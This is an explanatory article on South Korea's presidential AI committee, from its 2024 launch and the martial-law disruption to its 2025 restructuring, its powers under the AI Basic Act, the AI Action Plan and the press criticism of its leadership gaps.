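# South Korea's presidential AI committee: the 2024 launch, the 2025 restructuring and how it has been judged

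## The committee President Yoon launched in September 2024

The National AI Committee (국가인공지능위원회, officially the Presidential Committee on AI) was South Korea's highest body for AI policy. President Yoon Suk Yeol launched it on 26 September 2024 with himself as chair. On 8 September 2025 the government of his successor, Lee Jae Myung, replaced it with the National AI Strategy Committee. *South Korea launches reorganized AI committee to speed up sector's development* (Yoo, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex, describes the new body as a reorganised committee with expanded powers.

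The president chairs the committee because several ministries share responsibility for AI. The Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) leads. In June 2025 the National Policy Planning Committee, which turned Lee's campaign pledges into a programme of government, pointed out that the ministries of industry and of land and transport also hold parts of it, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *National Policy Planning Committee* (2025). The president can overrule all the ministers, who each have a budget to defend and cannot overrule one another.

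Koreans use the term "control tower" (컨트롤타워) for a body that is supposed to direct and coordinate every ministry on one subject. The Asia Business Daily's *Let Us Reinstate the Deputy Prime Minister for Science and Technology* (2025) takes as its model the post of deputy prime minister for science, which existed for three years in the 2000s. That official had real authority over how the state divided its research budget, and a former vice-minister, Jung Yoon, recalled that attendance at the science ministers' meetings was better than at cabinet. On this view, a control tower needs a high-ranking chair, which the National AI Committee had, and power over money.

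On 26 December 2024, parliament passed the AI Basic Act, the general law that promotes and regulates AI. The act took effect in January 2026. The Korea AI Safety Institute (AISI) is the state body that evaluates the risks of AI models.

### From a ministry's council to a president's committee

The committee grew out of a smaller one, the AI Strategy High-Level Council, which the science ministry set up in April 2024. According to Smart City Korea's *Government launches 'AI Strategy Highest Level Council'* (2024), the council was meant to bring the public and private sectors together and make South Korea one of the top three AI powers. That month Yoon announced an "AI-semiconductor initiative", which promised 9.4 trillion won for AI and AI chips by 2027 and a 1.4 trillion won fund for chipmakers. At the same time, he announced that he would create an AI committee under his own supervision.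 In May he hosted the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting whose declaration named safety, innovation and inclusivity as its principles.

On 30 July the cabinet approved the decree that raised the ministry's council to a presidential committee. The Asia Business Daily's *"Steering AI Policy Direction" Establishment of 'National AI Committee'* (2024) reports that the committee could have up to 45 members, with those from outside government appointed for two years, and that its remit included research investment, data centres, regulation, ethics and the effects of AI on schools and work.

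Yoon chaired the 43-member committee. He appointed 30 private members, who served alongside ten ministers and agency heads, the president's senior secretary for science and technology, and a deputy director of the National Security Office. Yoon chose one of the private members, Taejae University president Yeom Jaeho, as vice-chair. *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024), a statement by the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, lists five subcommittees and their heads.

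| Subcommittee | Head |
|---|---|
| Technology and innovation | Cho Sung-bae, Yonsei University |
| Industry and public sector | Go Jin, former chair of the presidential committee on digital government |
| Talent and infrastructure | Kim Sun, Seoul National University |
| Law and regulation | Kang Min-goo, head of the law firm Doul |
| Safety and trust | Oh Hye-yeon, KAIST (a science and technology university) |

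Three of the five are professors of computing. The government members included the ministers of finance, education, science, foreign affairs, the interior, culture and industry, and the heads of the agencies for communications, personal data and digital government. The ministers of health, defence, the environment and small business had no seats, and neither did the labour minister, although the committee's remit included work. Lee's government later gave seats to all five ministers, as the law firm Shin & Kim noted in *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025). The Heinrich Böll Foundation has since asked, in *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, whether policy across the whole drive for AI leadership meaningfully reflects the voices of citizens and workers. The list of ministers suggests that workers had little voice in the 2024 committee.

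### What the first meeting announced

Yoon launched the committee and held its first meeting on the same morning, in the Seoul hotel where Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He set a goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers by 2027. He said experts already counted it among six leading countries, with the United States, China, Singapore, France and the United Kingdom. He also wanted to change the rules on copyright and personal data to keep their core values without obstructing innovation, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Yoon "Leap to Top 3 AI Powers by 2027"* (2024).

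The main public project was a National AI Computing Centre, which the state and private investors would build for 2 trillion won (about $1.5 billion). The presidential office said it would raise the country's capacity fifteenfold, to more than two exaflops, or two billion billion operations a second. That equals 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the standard high-end processor for training AI, according to the Maeil Business report on Daum News, *Korea sets goal to become one of top three AI leaders* (2024). By January 2025 the government had reduced the plan to the equivalent of at least 15,000 H100s, still for 2 trillion won.

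Private companies pledged the largest sum of the day. Park Sang-wook, the senior secretary for science and technology, told reporters that the private sector would invest 65 trillion won (about $49 billion) in AI over four years, starting in 2024, and that the government would help with special tax incentives (*Korean companies pledge to invest 65 trillion won in AI*, Korea JoongAng Daily, on Daum News, 2024). *Korea Inc. to invest W65tr in AI in 4 years* (The Korea Herald, on Daum News, 2024) attributed the promise to private technology companies and gave 2027 as its end. Kwak Noh-jung, chief executive of the chipmaker SK hynix, presented the private sector's plans at the meeting. The sum is a weak measure of what the committee achieved, because neither newspaper broke it down by company or separated new money from spending that firms had already planned.

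On the day of the launch, Yoo (2024) judged in *South Korea declares 'all-out' effort to be a world AI leader* that the event put promoting industry first. The programme supports this view. Yeom presented the committee's mission, the science minister outlined the coming national strategy, Kwak spoke on investment and the vice-minister of industry spoke on bringing AI into factories and firms. None of the four presentations was about safety, although it had a subcommittee and came up in the discussion afterwards, along with copyright and privacy. Yoon's own warnings concerned fake news, deepfakes and the digital divide. The presidential office described the planned AISI as a body that would specialise in AI-related crimes such as deepfakes.

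### Martial law and a suspended chair

The committee held its first workshop on 2 December 2024. The science ministry announced that the committee would produce a national AI strategy in the first quarter of 2025 (*Presidential AI committee to devise nat'l AI strategy early next year*, The Korea Times, 2024). The government had also raised the AI budget for 2025 from 1.4 trillion won to 1.8 trillion. The new total is about a ninth of the companies' pledge per year, if they spread it evenly.

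The next night Yoon declared martial law. Parliament voted it down within hours and, after a failed first attempt, impeached him on 14 December by 204 votes to 85, with twelve members of his own party voting in favour, according to the Arms Control Association's *South Korean President Impeached*. The vote suspended Yoon, who also chaired the committee, from office. The prime minister, Han Duck-soo, became acting president, but the opposition moved to impeach him too. The day before the vote on Han, Fortune (2024) reported that the finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, was next in line. Choi took over the following day.

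Three days before Yoon's impeachment, Yoo (2024) warned in *South Korea's AI ambitions become early victim of political deadlock* that the country risked falling behind in a race where time mattered most. In a longer piece for the Korea Herald on 3 February 2025, *DeepSeek's advice for South Korea's AI ambitions*, Yoo (2025) noted that the suspended president was the committee's "sole chair" and called the country "virtually at a standstill" on AI. Yoo allowed three exceptions: the opening of AISI in November, the passage of the AI Basic Act in December and the science ministry's policy plans for 2025.

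Yoo blamed martial law only in part. Even before the crisis, Yoo argued, the government had refused to raise funding for AI and other core technologies because it cared more about holding down public debt. The science ministry blamed parliament for cutting the total budget and ignoring its request for more AI money. The ministry said it had made that request after the usual deadline because the industry was moving so fast. Members of both main parties said they had nearly agreed on more AI spending before other disputes stopped them. It is hard to say how much a working committee would have changed. A sitting president could at least have pressed the finance ministry, but from mid-December nobody fully held that office.

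### The February meeting and the missing strategy

The committee still held its third meeting on 20 February 2025, led by Choi, and adopted two plans. Jie (2025) covered the meeting in *Acting president outlines plan to develop 'Korean ChatGPT'*.

The science minister submitted the larger one, 국가인공지능위원회's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), a plan to strengthen the country's AI capability by expanding its computing power. It responded to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had shaken markets a month earlier. The plan begins with the country's shortage of chips. In 2023 all of South Korea had about 2,000 H100 chips, while Meta and Microsoft had some 150,000 each. One Korean company needed 120 days to train a model on 512 chips. A global competitor had trained a model more than ten times as large in 54 days, using about 16,000 chips.

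Under the plan, the state would immediately rent whatever chips it could find, then secure 10,000 high-end ones by the end of 2025 and reach 18,000 by mid-2026 with the help of a new supercomputer. The National AI Computing Centre would follow, with Korean-made chips supplying half its capacity by 2030. The 10,000 figure is a rough estimate that assumes ten companies each need 2,000 chips to build a model and receive support in half-year turns. The plan also created "World Best LLM", a contest in which selected teams would get chips and data to build a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) of the highest international standard.

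AISI was allocated 3.6 billion won to strengthen cooperation with other countries. This was the plan's only line on AISI, and it appeared under disasters and safety, next to a project on AI surveillance cameras. Under the same plan, about 930 billion won would go to research on artificial general intelligence over seven years, meaning AI that can match a skilled adult across tasks.

The minister for small business, whose ministry had no regular seat on the committee, presented the other plan, 국가인공지능위원회's *AI 스타트업 육성을 통한 AI 활용 확산방안* (2025). The plan's targets were five AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion each by 2027, up from none, and a rise for the country from twelfth to fifth place in the use of AI by smaller firms.

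Money for the computing plan had to wait for a supplementary budget. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. Eleven days later, in a joint follow-up paper, *'국가 AI역량 강화방안' 후속조치* (관계부처 합동, 2025), the ministries asked for 1.84 trillion won on top of the 181 billion that the same programmes had in the original budget. Computing accounted for 88 per cent of the increase. The February plan had priced the 10,000 chips at about 0.8 trillion won, but the new figure was 1.46 trillion, which also covered servers and the software to run them. The new government kept this part of the programme. In July 2025 the science ministry announced that it would spend about 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 chips through three Korean cloud companies, according to the OECD's policy database, under *국가인공지능위원회*.

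The computing centre did worse. The government had been looking for a private partner since January and hoped to found the joint company by October, but in September the successor committee had to approve a plan to reopen the bidding.

The national strategy seems never to have appeared. The February plan covers chips, models, talent and the spread of AI through the economy, but omits most of what the law and safety subcommittees were set up to discuss. The ministries' April paper does not mention a strategy, though the deadline for one had passed two weeks earlier. In May The Asia Business Daily wrote that the country still lacked a clear national strategy and a strong central coordinating body. It attributed this partly to the turmoil after martial law, and also to confusion over research budgets and ministries protecting their own jurisdictions. This is the harshest of the press judgements,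 because it judges the committee by the purpose for which Yoon created it, but the article was also campaigning for a different remedy, a deputy prime minister for science.

The February plan had told ministries to report their progress to the committee every six months, and the April paper repeated this. The first of those reports would have been due around August. By then Lee had won the presidential election of 3 June. *Lee to Remain as Chairman of AI Power Committee* (The Asia Business Daily, 2025) reported that he had announced in April, while still a candidate, that he would reorganise the committee to strengthen its substance. The article called the committee a presidential advisory body.

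## What the decrees and the AI Basic Act say about the committee's powers

Lee pledged during his campaign to strengthen the National AI Committee so that the president could lead AI policy directly, as Shin & Kim recalled when the new decree came out. Yoon had already chaired the committee, at least until his suspension, so to keep the pledge Lee had to change what the committee could decide and who ran it between meetings. He did both by decree in September 2025. In January 2026, the AI Basic Act gave the committee a statutory basis as well.

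### One decree replaces another

In South Korea the cabinet approves a presidential decree and the president signs it. Parliament doesn't vote on it, so a new president can issue a decree to undo what an earlier one set up this way. Lee's decree took less than eight weeks. The science ministry published a draft on 14 July 2025 and took comments until 28 July, and Presidential Decree No. 35735 came into force on 4 September.

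The draft would only have amended Yoon's decree, but the final version repealed it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee*, the terms of all serving members expired immediately before the new decree took effect. The old committee's resolutions stayed valid, and its support team moved to the new body with its work and budget. Yoon's private members had served just over eleven months of their two-year terms. The July draft guaranteed new private members a fixed two-year term, as MLex (2025) reported, but at that point the guarantee was no stronger than the one Yoon's members had lost.

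The table draws mainly on Shin & Kim's comparison of the two bodies.

| | National AI Committee, 2024 decree | Strategy Committee, 2025 decree |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | President | President |
| Members | Up to 45 | 50 |
| Vice-chairs | One | Three |
| Private vice-chair | Part-time | Full-time |
| Ministries added | | Defence, health, environment, labour, small business |
| Council of AI officers | None | CAIO council |
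| Powers | Main AI policies, research and investment strategy, data centres, regulation | The same, plus long-term strategy, coordination between ministries, and checks on implementation and performance |

The full-time vice-chair is probably the most useful change in membership. A president and a dozen ministers can meet only a few times a year, and under Yoon nobody of comparable rank worked on the committee's business every day.

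The extra ministries bring policy on soldiers, patients and workers into the committee's work, but they could also hinder it by adding parties to every dispute. One official expected the small business ministry to clash with the industry ministry over who brings AI into particular industries, according to the Asia Business Daily's *National AI Committee to Draw the 'Big Picture' for AI Policy*. The July draft also dropped the Korea Communications Commission and the committee on digital government from the membership.

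The decree also created a council of chief AI officers (the CAIO council), which is supposed to put the committee's decisions into practice. Each ministry on the committee names a vice-minister as its AI officer, and local governments name deputy mayors or officials of similar rank. These officials run their organisations from day to day, so they can carry out the decisions there. The president picks the council's chair from among the committee's members, and the job went to the AI senior secretary, who works in the presidential office. The standing vice-chair, who runs the committee, therefore does not chair the council.

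The council held its fifth meeting on 2 October 2026, according to the Electronic Times report *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재* (박, 2026). It now included agencies headed by officials of vice-ministerial rank. The council was created to remove barriers between ministries, but thirteen months after the decree its chair, the new AI senior secretary Lee Hae-min, told the meeting that these barriers still slow good policies.

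### The three added powers

The decree made the committee responsible for the national vision and the medium- and long-term strategy on AI. Yoon's committee had also promised a national strategy, but the task is now one of the committee's listed functions, and the Strategy Committee completed it with the AI Action Plan of February 2026.

The committee coordinates ministries on individual projects as well as general policy. If two ministries plan similar programmes, it can decide how to resolve the overlap. Before 2024 this work fell partly to the National Science and Technology Advisory Council, which the Asia Business Daily said had little effect because its decisions were not legally binding. Because the new committee is permanent, it can also keep track of what the ministries agreed to. Someone in the industry told the newspaper that the government used to convene a temporary committee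 for each new AI policy, which then disappeared.

The committee also gained the power to check whether ministries carry out AI policies and to manage their performance. Yoon's committee had asked for progress reports every six months, but only as part of its computing plan. The new decree makes checking a general function that covers all the ministries' AI projects.

MLex's *South Korea enacts regulation on reorganized national AI strategy committee* (2025) describes the decree as a deliberate move from an industry-centred model to a broader strategy that includes security and oversight. The new seats for defence, health and labour support that reading. The three added powers don't show whether the strategy is broader, since a government could use them all to pursue a purely industrial policy.

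### From decree to statute

The AI Basic Act passed parliament in December 2024, became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies must tell users when a service runs on AI and label AI-generated content. If a system's training computation exceeds a threshold, which the draft enforcement decree set at 10^26 operations, the company must manage the system's risks throughout its life and report to the science ministry. "High-impact" AI means systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as health care, nuclear power, hiring, lending and school assessment. Operators of these systems need a risk management plan, human oversight and, where feasible, explanations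 of results. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in Korea. The act also provides for assessments of the effect on basic rights, but operators only have to make an effort to carry them out, according to the Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The government promised an initial grace period without fines.

As originally issued, Article 7 of the AI Basic Act (Act No. 20676) provides for the National AI Committee (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025). Lee's decree replaced that committee in September, when the act was already law but not yet in force. A decree ranks below a statute and cannot change its text, so without an amendment the act would have come into force with the name of a committee that Lee had abolished.

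Parliament removed the mismatch in time. Two sets of amendments became law on 1 October 2025 and 20 January 2026, the second only two days before the act took effect. In the amended act's contents list, from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), the title of Article 7 uses the Strategy Committee's name. The amended act also has three extra articles, one on help with the cost of using AI products and two on research institutes. All three promote AI, which fits the legal scholar Yang Seung-yeop's description of the original act, in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), as a mixture of the European and American approaches that leans towards promoting industry.

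According to Digital Today, the committee became a statutory body in January 2026. The main gain is that it is harder to abolish. Yoon could create a committee by decree despite an opposition majority in parliament, but neither he nor any future president could abolish a statutory one without parliament's agreement. The statute also made ministries' duty to respond to the committee's recommendations legally binding. It did not lead the full committee to meet more often. After confirming the AI Action Plan in February, the full committee did not meet again for more than eight months.

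### Advice or control

Lee's decree widened the range of matters the committee could decide, but the old committee already had the power to make formal decisions. Korean administrative language distinguishes giving advice (자문) from deliberating and resolving (심의·의결), which ends in a formal decision. The computing plan of February 2025 went before the old committee (국가인공지능위원회) as an item for resolution, to be resolved "as attached". Shin & Kim wrote that the old committee had concentrated on giving advice, while the new one would be responsible for strategy and its execution. Their own table, however, presents the three new powers as additions to the matters on which the committee deliberates and resolves. The old committee looked advisory largely because there was no working president for most of its short existence.

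Under Article 8 of the act, when the committee recommends a change to a law or a system, the responsible ministry must draw up a plan for making the change. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that this makes the committee a "de facto master regulator". ITIF says the health ministry understands medical AI and the transport ministry understands self-driving cars, while a central committee with broad but shallow knowledge will write bad rules for both. It wants parliament to leave the committee in charge of the national strategy but take away its power over regulation.

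The worry about expertise is reasonable, but the description seems to overstate the power. A ministry has to produce a plan, but it writes the plan itself, and parliament still has to pass any new statute the change requires. ITIF mentions no penalty for a ministry that plans slowly or badly, and the fines it describes are for breaches such as failing to disclose the use of AI. People in Korean industry feared instead that the committee would have too little power. One told the Asia Business Daily in July 2025 that, with an AI senior secretary already overseeing policy, the committee might be unable to settle disputes between ministries and could become a formality. The proposed remedy was to appoint influential people as standing vice-chair and subcommittee heads, which would make the committee's control depend more on their influence than on Article 8.

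The committee has even less power over budgets. Shin & Kim's list of its powers includes nothing equal to the authority over research budgets that the deputy prime minister for science once had, and the closest item, a strategy for research and investment, was already there under Yoon. ITIF writes that the committee has authority to allocate resources across AI programmes, but it describes only subcommittees that help to review and align the government's AI budget, which it puts at 10.1 trillion won for 2026. In March 2026, according to Digital Today, the committee published a combined list of 741 AI projects in 41 ministries and agencies, worth 9.9 trillion won. Such a list makes duplicate projects easier to find, but the budget year had already begun, and publishing a ministry's spending does not give the committee the power to move it.

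The science ministry does most of the work that companies will notice. It writes the act's enforcement decree, receives the risk reports on the largest systems and confirms whether a system counts as high-impact. Under Article 12, AISI also belongs to the ministry. Every three years the science minister must draw up a basic plan for AI with the other ministries, and the committee approves it. The current plan, for 2026 to 2028, is the same document as the AI Action Plan, and its title page names both the committee and the ministry. The ministry also announced the draft of the decree that reorganised the committee, and its minister countersigned the final text.

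The agenda of the Strategy Committee's first meeting shows the same division. According to ITIF, the committee led on the Action Plan and its own operating rules, while ministries led on the computing centre and the rules under the AI Basic Act. The committee could approve all four items, but the ministries had the staff and budgets to carry out the last two.

### The legislative framework of November 2026

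On 6 November 2026 the committee used its powers to adopt an AI legislative framework, a set of principles for ministries that draft or amend laws on AI. It did so because of the number of AI bills. Between 30 May 2024, when the current National Assembly opened, and 19 October 2026, members and the government introduced 477 bills that mention AI, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. 박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, gives the monthly increase as about 4.7 times. Counting the recent period as 29 months gives about 4.6 times, or 16.4 bills a month against 3.5. Rounding probably explains the difference, because the period is slightly shorter than 29 months. The count is a loose measure of AI regulation, since it includes any bill that mentions AI, whatever its main subject.

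The framework sets four directions for legislation:

- build on the AI Basic Act
- close the gap in defence and national security
- make regulation more predictable for companies
- respond quickly when AI causes harm

김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that if the AI Basic Act or another existing law can deal with a problem, ministries should amend that law or the rules under it before they propose a separate statute. For defence and national security, the government will consider a separate law first, because the AI Basic Act does not apply to them. The committee also allowed for separate laws in areas such as AI data centres, where it thinks Korean industry needs legislation quickly.

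For companies, the framework emphasises clarifying the standards they already have to meet rather than adding duties. The government will move fast on new legislation only if misuse of AI creates a real danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights and existing laws can't deal with it. This part of the framework would give a ministry little support for legislating against a danger that had not yet materialised.

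There is a good case for preferring to amend existing laws. A hospital that uses AI already works under medical law, data protection law and the AI Basic Act, and a fourth statute with its own definitions could easily contradict the other three. The drawback is that new problems have to fit into laws that parliament wrote for other purposes. ITIF's objection to central control has less force here, because amending a medical or transport law leaves the drafting with the ministry that knows the field.

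It is less clear how far the framework binds ministries. In *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*, 조 (2026) reported that Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice-chair, described it as a direction that ministries will follow when they make or amend their own laws. 김 describes it less forcefully, saying that the committee will help ministries use the framework as a standard for reviewing their proposals and will check whether they do. This would apply to lawmaking the power to check implementation that Lee's decree added. It gives the committee grounds to question a minister about a bill that departs from the framework, but nothing in the reported terms lets it stop the bill. A minister who resisted would be opposing a committee chaired by the president, although Ha presided over the meeting that adopted the framework.

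Members of parliament don't have to follow it. They can introduce any bills they like, and they have been the main source of AI law. Parliament made the AI Basic Act by merging 19 bills, and Shin & Kim, in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), attribute all of them to members: five from Yoon's party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides. One of the opposition sponsors was Lee Hae-min, now the AI senior secretary. The committee can best influence parliament through the ministries, which give their opinions on members' bills while the Assembly's committees discuss them. If the ministries all argue from the same framework, some overlapping bills may fail or become amendments to the AI Basic Act, though members will still decide which ones.

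## What the Strategy Committee reports and how the Korean press judges it

The committee's reports are the fullest record of how it has used these powers. It published a list of results at the end of May 2026 and presented a performance report on 8 September 2026, its first anniversary. It had no full-time head for most of the time between the two, which prompted most of the criticism in the press.

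### A plan with 326 recommendations

The members set the direction of the AI Action Plan at the launch meeting on 8 September 2025, and a smaller steering committee took up the work three days later. By 16 September there were eight subcommittees, and the committee aimed to finish the plan by November, according to the Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Ramps Up Activities*.

By the end of May 2026 the committee had ten subcommittees, two special committees and a task force. Digital Today reported about 300 subcommittee meetings, more than one a day. The CAIO council had met four times and the full committee only twice.

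The committee drew on about 100 of those meetings, an overnight debate and a discussion in the CAIO council for the first draft of the plan. It published the draft in December, explained it to 330 organisations on 30 December and received 559 public comments. It confirmed the plan on 25 February 2026, three months later than it had first intended, and spent most of the extra time on consultation.

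The Action Plan has three pillars, which it divides into 12 areas and 99 tasks.

| Pillar | Areas | One of its aims |
|---|---|---|
| AI innovation ecosystem | Computing and data, next-generation technology, talent, models, regulation | At least 50,000 advanced AI chips by the end of 2028 |
| Nationwide shift to AI | Industry, public services, regions, culture, defence | First place in world manufacturing by 2030 |
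| Global "AI basic society" | Welfare, work and education at home; cooperation abroad | Welfare that people no longer have to apply for |

Each of the 326 recommendations names a ministry and usually sets a deadline. The science ministry leads on 121, followed by education with 32 and industry with 31, and the committee gave itself nine. Ministries had to complete 81 by the end of March 2026, five weeks after the committee confirmed the plan. Another 185 are due later that year, and the remaining 60 are due from 2027 onwards.

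The committee published its list of AI projects too late to change the 2026 budget, but it started earlier on the 2027 budget. At a steering committee meeting on 14 May, ministries discussed the help they had received planning new AI research projects for 2027 and agreed to extend it to projects outside research. They also discussed how to use the AI indicators in the government's annual assessment of ministries. The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (2026) reported both points ("Baek Kyun" is a mistranslation of Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister). The assessment could matter more than the list, because a bad mark gives a minister a reason to act.

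### From a fire to a ministry's work list

The plan's recommendations on the state's computer systems are a practical example of coordination. On 26 September 2025 a worker at the government data centre in Daejeon was moving lithium-ion batteries when one caught fire. All 709 government systems in the centre stopped, and restoring them all took 95 days. On 28 September Lee ordered the committee to redesign how the state manages its information systems, according to the committee's paper on the reform, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026).

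The committee formed a task force two days after the order. The Action Plan took up the task force's work and called for using private companies' skills to make public systems more resilient and for a single expert body to run those systems. On the day it confirmed the plan, the committee announced that, as first steps, the government would build 134 backup systems in 2026 and test backups in private clouds for three essential systems, including the postal service's.

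The work then passed to the ministries. By mid-May the interior ministry, with the science ministry and the intelligence service, had drawn up an outline for moving government systems to the cloud. It planned to assess every core system and finish the full plan by the end of the year.

The committee produced a design in response to an order, and a ministry turned that design into a programme with dates. This was a fairly easy case because the president had given the order himself after a public disaster, and no ministry had much to gain by resisting.

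Copyright was harder, because AI companies want to train their models on works whose creators want to be paid. The Action Plan proposes letting developers use a work first and pay later if no market exists for that kind of work and the owner has not refused. The committee held an open meeting in January with the associations involved. On 26 February it agreed on four tasks with the ministers of science and culture. The agreement did not itself change the law, but it brought together two ministries whose constituencies are on opposite sides of the dispute.

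In April the committee also agreed with the interior and culture ministries to restrict government email attachments in hwp, a Korean word-processor format that AI systems have trouble reading. This was a smaller matter, but no single ministry could have decided it for the whole government.

### How much the reports can prove

In April 2026, 31 ministries assessed their own progress on the plan, and experts in the committee's subcommittees reviewed the results. They found 288 of the 326 recommendations (88 per cent) on schedule and 38 in need of more work. Only 81 recommendations had fallen due by then, so most of the 288 were not yet due. The totals don't show how many of the 38 were due. The share of due recommendations that needed more work would be about 12 per cent if the 38 were spread evenly over the plan, and almost half if all of them were due.

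Some of the progress also began before the committee did. The review counted the distribution of 13,000 AI chips, but the science ministry had announced their purchase two months before the committee's launch. The Asia Business Daily's breakdown of the chips adds up to only 10,000. The plan also required the science ministry to write a strategy by the end of March for "K-Moonshot", a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The ministry finished the strategy in February, the month the committee confirmed the plan, so it was almost certainly working on it already.

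The anniversary report has the same weakness. Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished* lists the results by subcommittee, and most of them are documents: strategies for manufacturing and science, a plan for humanoid robots, a roadmap for self-driving cars, and a plan for job security as industries change. A few are more tangible, such as a catalogue of defence data.

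These reports are good evidence that the committee worked hard and that ministries took part, but they don't show what the ministries would have done without it. For instance, the technology subcommittee takes credit for incentives in the new AI data centre act that favour sites outside the Seoul region. Lee Hae-min, a member of parliament at the time, also counts the act as a personal achievement, and the science ministry had campaigned for it. All three probably helped, but the reports don't show how much each contributed.

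One of the nine recommendations the committee gave itself would have been a better test. The committee was supposed to work out by the end of June 2026 how the government's chief officers for technology, AI and data would divide their responsibilities. The plan describes the current arrangements for data as fragmented, with four separate bodies for supervision and disputes. Money Today's list of results does not include the new division of responsibilities. This is only weak evidence that the work was late, because a newspaper summary can leave things out, but the deadline fell in the middle of the leadership gap.

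### Four months without a full-time vice-chair

Ha Jung-woo, the first AI senior secretary, submitted his resignation on 28 April 2026. Yi (2026) wrote in The Korea Times that critics objected to the vacancy it would create. Ha left the next day for the ruling Democratic Party, which wanted him to stand for parliament in Busan in the 3 June by-elections. On 6 May the party also recruited Im Moon-young, the standing vice-chair, to stand in Gwangju. Im won the Gwangju seat, but Ha lost in Busan.

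The first reactions were about timing. The Korea Times editorial *Regretful departure of AI aide* (2026) called Ha's exit premature and argued that it undermined the country's AI ambitions. Financial News' *AI Policy Chiefs Enter Election Race, Raising Fears of a Leadership Vacuum* (2026) warned that the people responsible for coordinating the ministries had left while the climate and industry ministries were in dispute over the data centre bill and five ministries shared responsibility for attracting foreign AI specialists.

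On 14 May the committee announced that Bae, a deputy prime minister and the science minister, would also serve as standing vice-chair. The appointment kept the committee running, but without the full-time vice-chair that Lee's decree had created. It also created a conflict of interest, because Bae's first official task was to preside over the review of the Action Plan, and Bae's ministry leads on more than a third of the plan's recommendations.

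The search for successors took all summer. In mid-June, *AI 수석에 AWS 이기혁 내정* (장, 2026) reported in ZDNet Korea that the government had chosen Lee Ki-hyuk, who works with start-ups at Amazon's cloud business in Korea, as AI senior secretary. Three days later, the conservative People Power Party attacked the idea of bringing Ha back as vice-chair, calling it a "revolving-door" appointment that showed contempt for the public (*하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 검토에*, Edaily, 2026). By early July the government was reconsidering Lee Ki-hyuk.

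On 30 August the president finally filled both posts, MLex reported in *South Korean president fills two vacant AI policy posts, creates third* (2026). Ha returned as standing vice-chair and took office the next day. Lee Hae-min, a former Google engineer from the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party, became AI senior secretary.

### What the critics said, and Ha's answer

The Electronic Times, a technology daily also known as ETNews, followed the leadership vacancy most closely. On 8 June its reporter 박 warned that a long vacancy could make the country lose momentum. By August, in *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다*, 박 wrote that the search had stalled and that people in industry and universities no longer even heard rumours about candidates. 박 acknowledged that the science ministry was continuing work on its computing centre and on "AI for All", a programme to give every citizen access to AI, but argued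 that this only kept the country where it was while its competitors advanced.

유 (2026), in *'AI 3대 강국' 외치는데···사령탑은 언제 세울 건가*, a reporter's column for Newsway, complained that the government kept announcing that South Korea would be a top three AI power but had left the command post empty for more than two months.

In a more substantial column for ZDNet Korea, *AI 3강 달성...새 AI 컨트롤타워가 해야 할 일* (2026), Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, argues that the gap came just as the industry was moving from chatbots to agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. In Lee's view, Korea's strategy documents still relied on assumptions from the chatbot period. Lee wants the state to buy completed tasks instead of software licences, and to open public data so that agents can use it directly.

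This criticism is partly unfair to the Action Plan, which mentions agents several times and requires safeguards against their errors by the end of 2026. The criticism is more justified on data, because the plan's main data project is a platform that records where public and private data sets are. That helps people searching for data more than programs that need the data itself.

Ha replied to the criticism at a press conference on 31 August. He said that Bae had led the committee as co-vice-chair during the vacancy, which allowed its work to continue, according to iNews24's *하정우 "미토스 이후 AI 안보 중요성 더 커져"* (2026). But a day earlier he had said that many key issues had piled up during the four months without leadership, according to Money Today's *'Second Term of the National AI Strategy Committee'* (2026).

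The record supports both statements. Parliament had passed the data centre act by 14 May, about a week after Financial News reported the deadlock, although most of the bargaining must have happened before Im left. The steering committee met, and the science ministry's projects went ahead. But the CAIO council, which had lost its chair, did not meet between the end of May and 2 October. The legislative framework was on the steering committee's agenda in May and reached the full committee only in November. Work that one ministry could do alone seems to have suffered little, but work that required bringing ministries together, which the government had created the committee to do, was delayed.

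### Praise from a friendly panel, objections from outside

The best review of the committee's first year came during the gap. On 28 May the Electronic Times held a round table on the AI policies of Lee's first year, which 박 (2026) reported in *중소·중견기업 AX 확대…AI 컨트롤타워 역할 재편해야*. Participants judged that the government's policies and support programmes had prepared the country well. They wanted the benefits to spread over the next four years from large companies and memory chips to smaller firms and the rest of the AI industry. The headline also includes a call to reorganise the control tower's role.

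The praise is weaker evidence because three of the six panellists were close to the government. Lee Won-tae chaired the committee's special committee on security, Kim Deuk-jung was deputy head of a state agency that promotes the IT industry, and Lee Hae-min became AI senior secretary three months later. Their closeness to the government makes the call for reorganisation more credible, since they had little reason to invent a problem.

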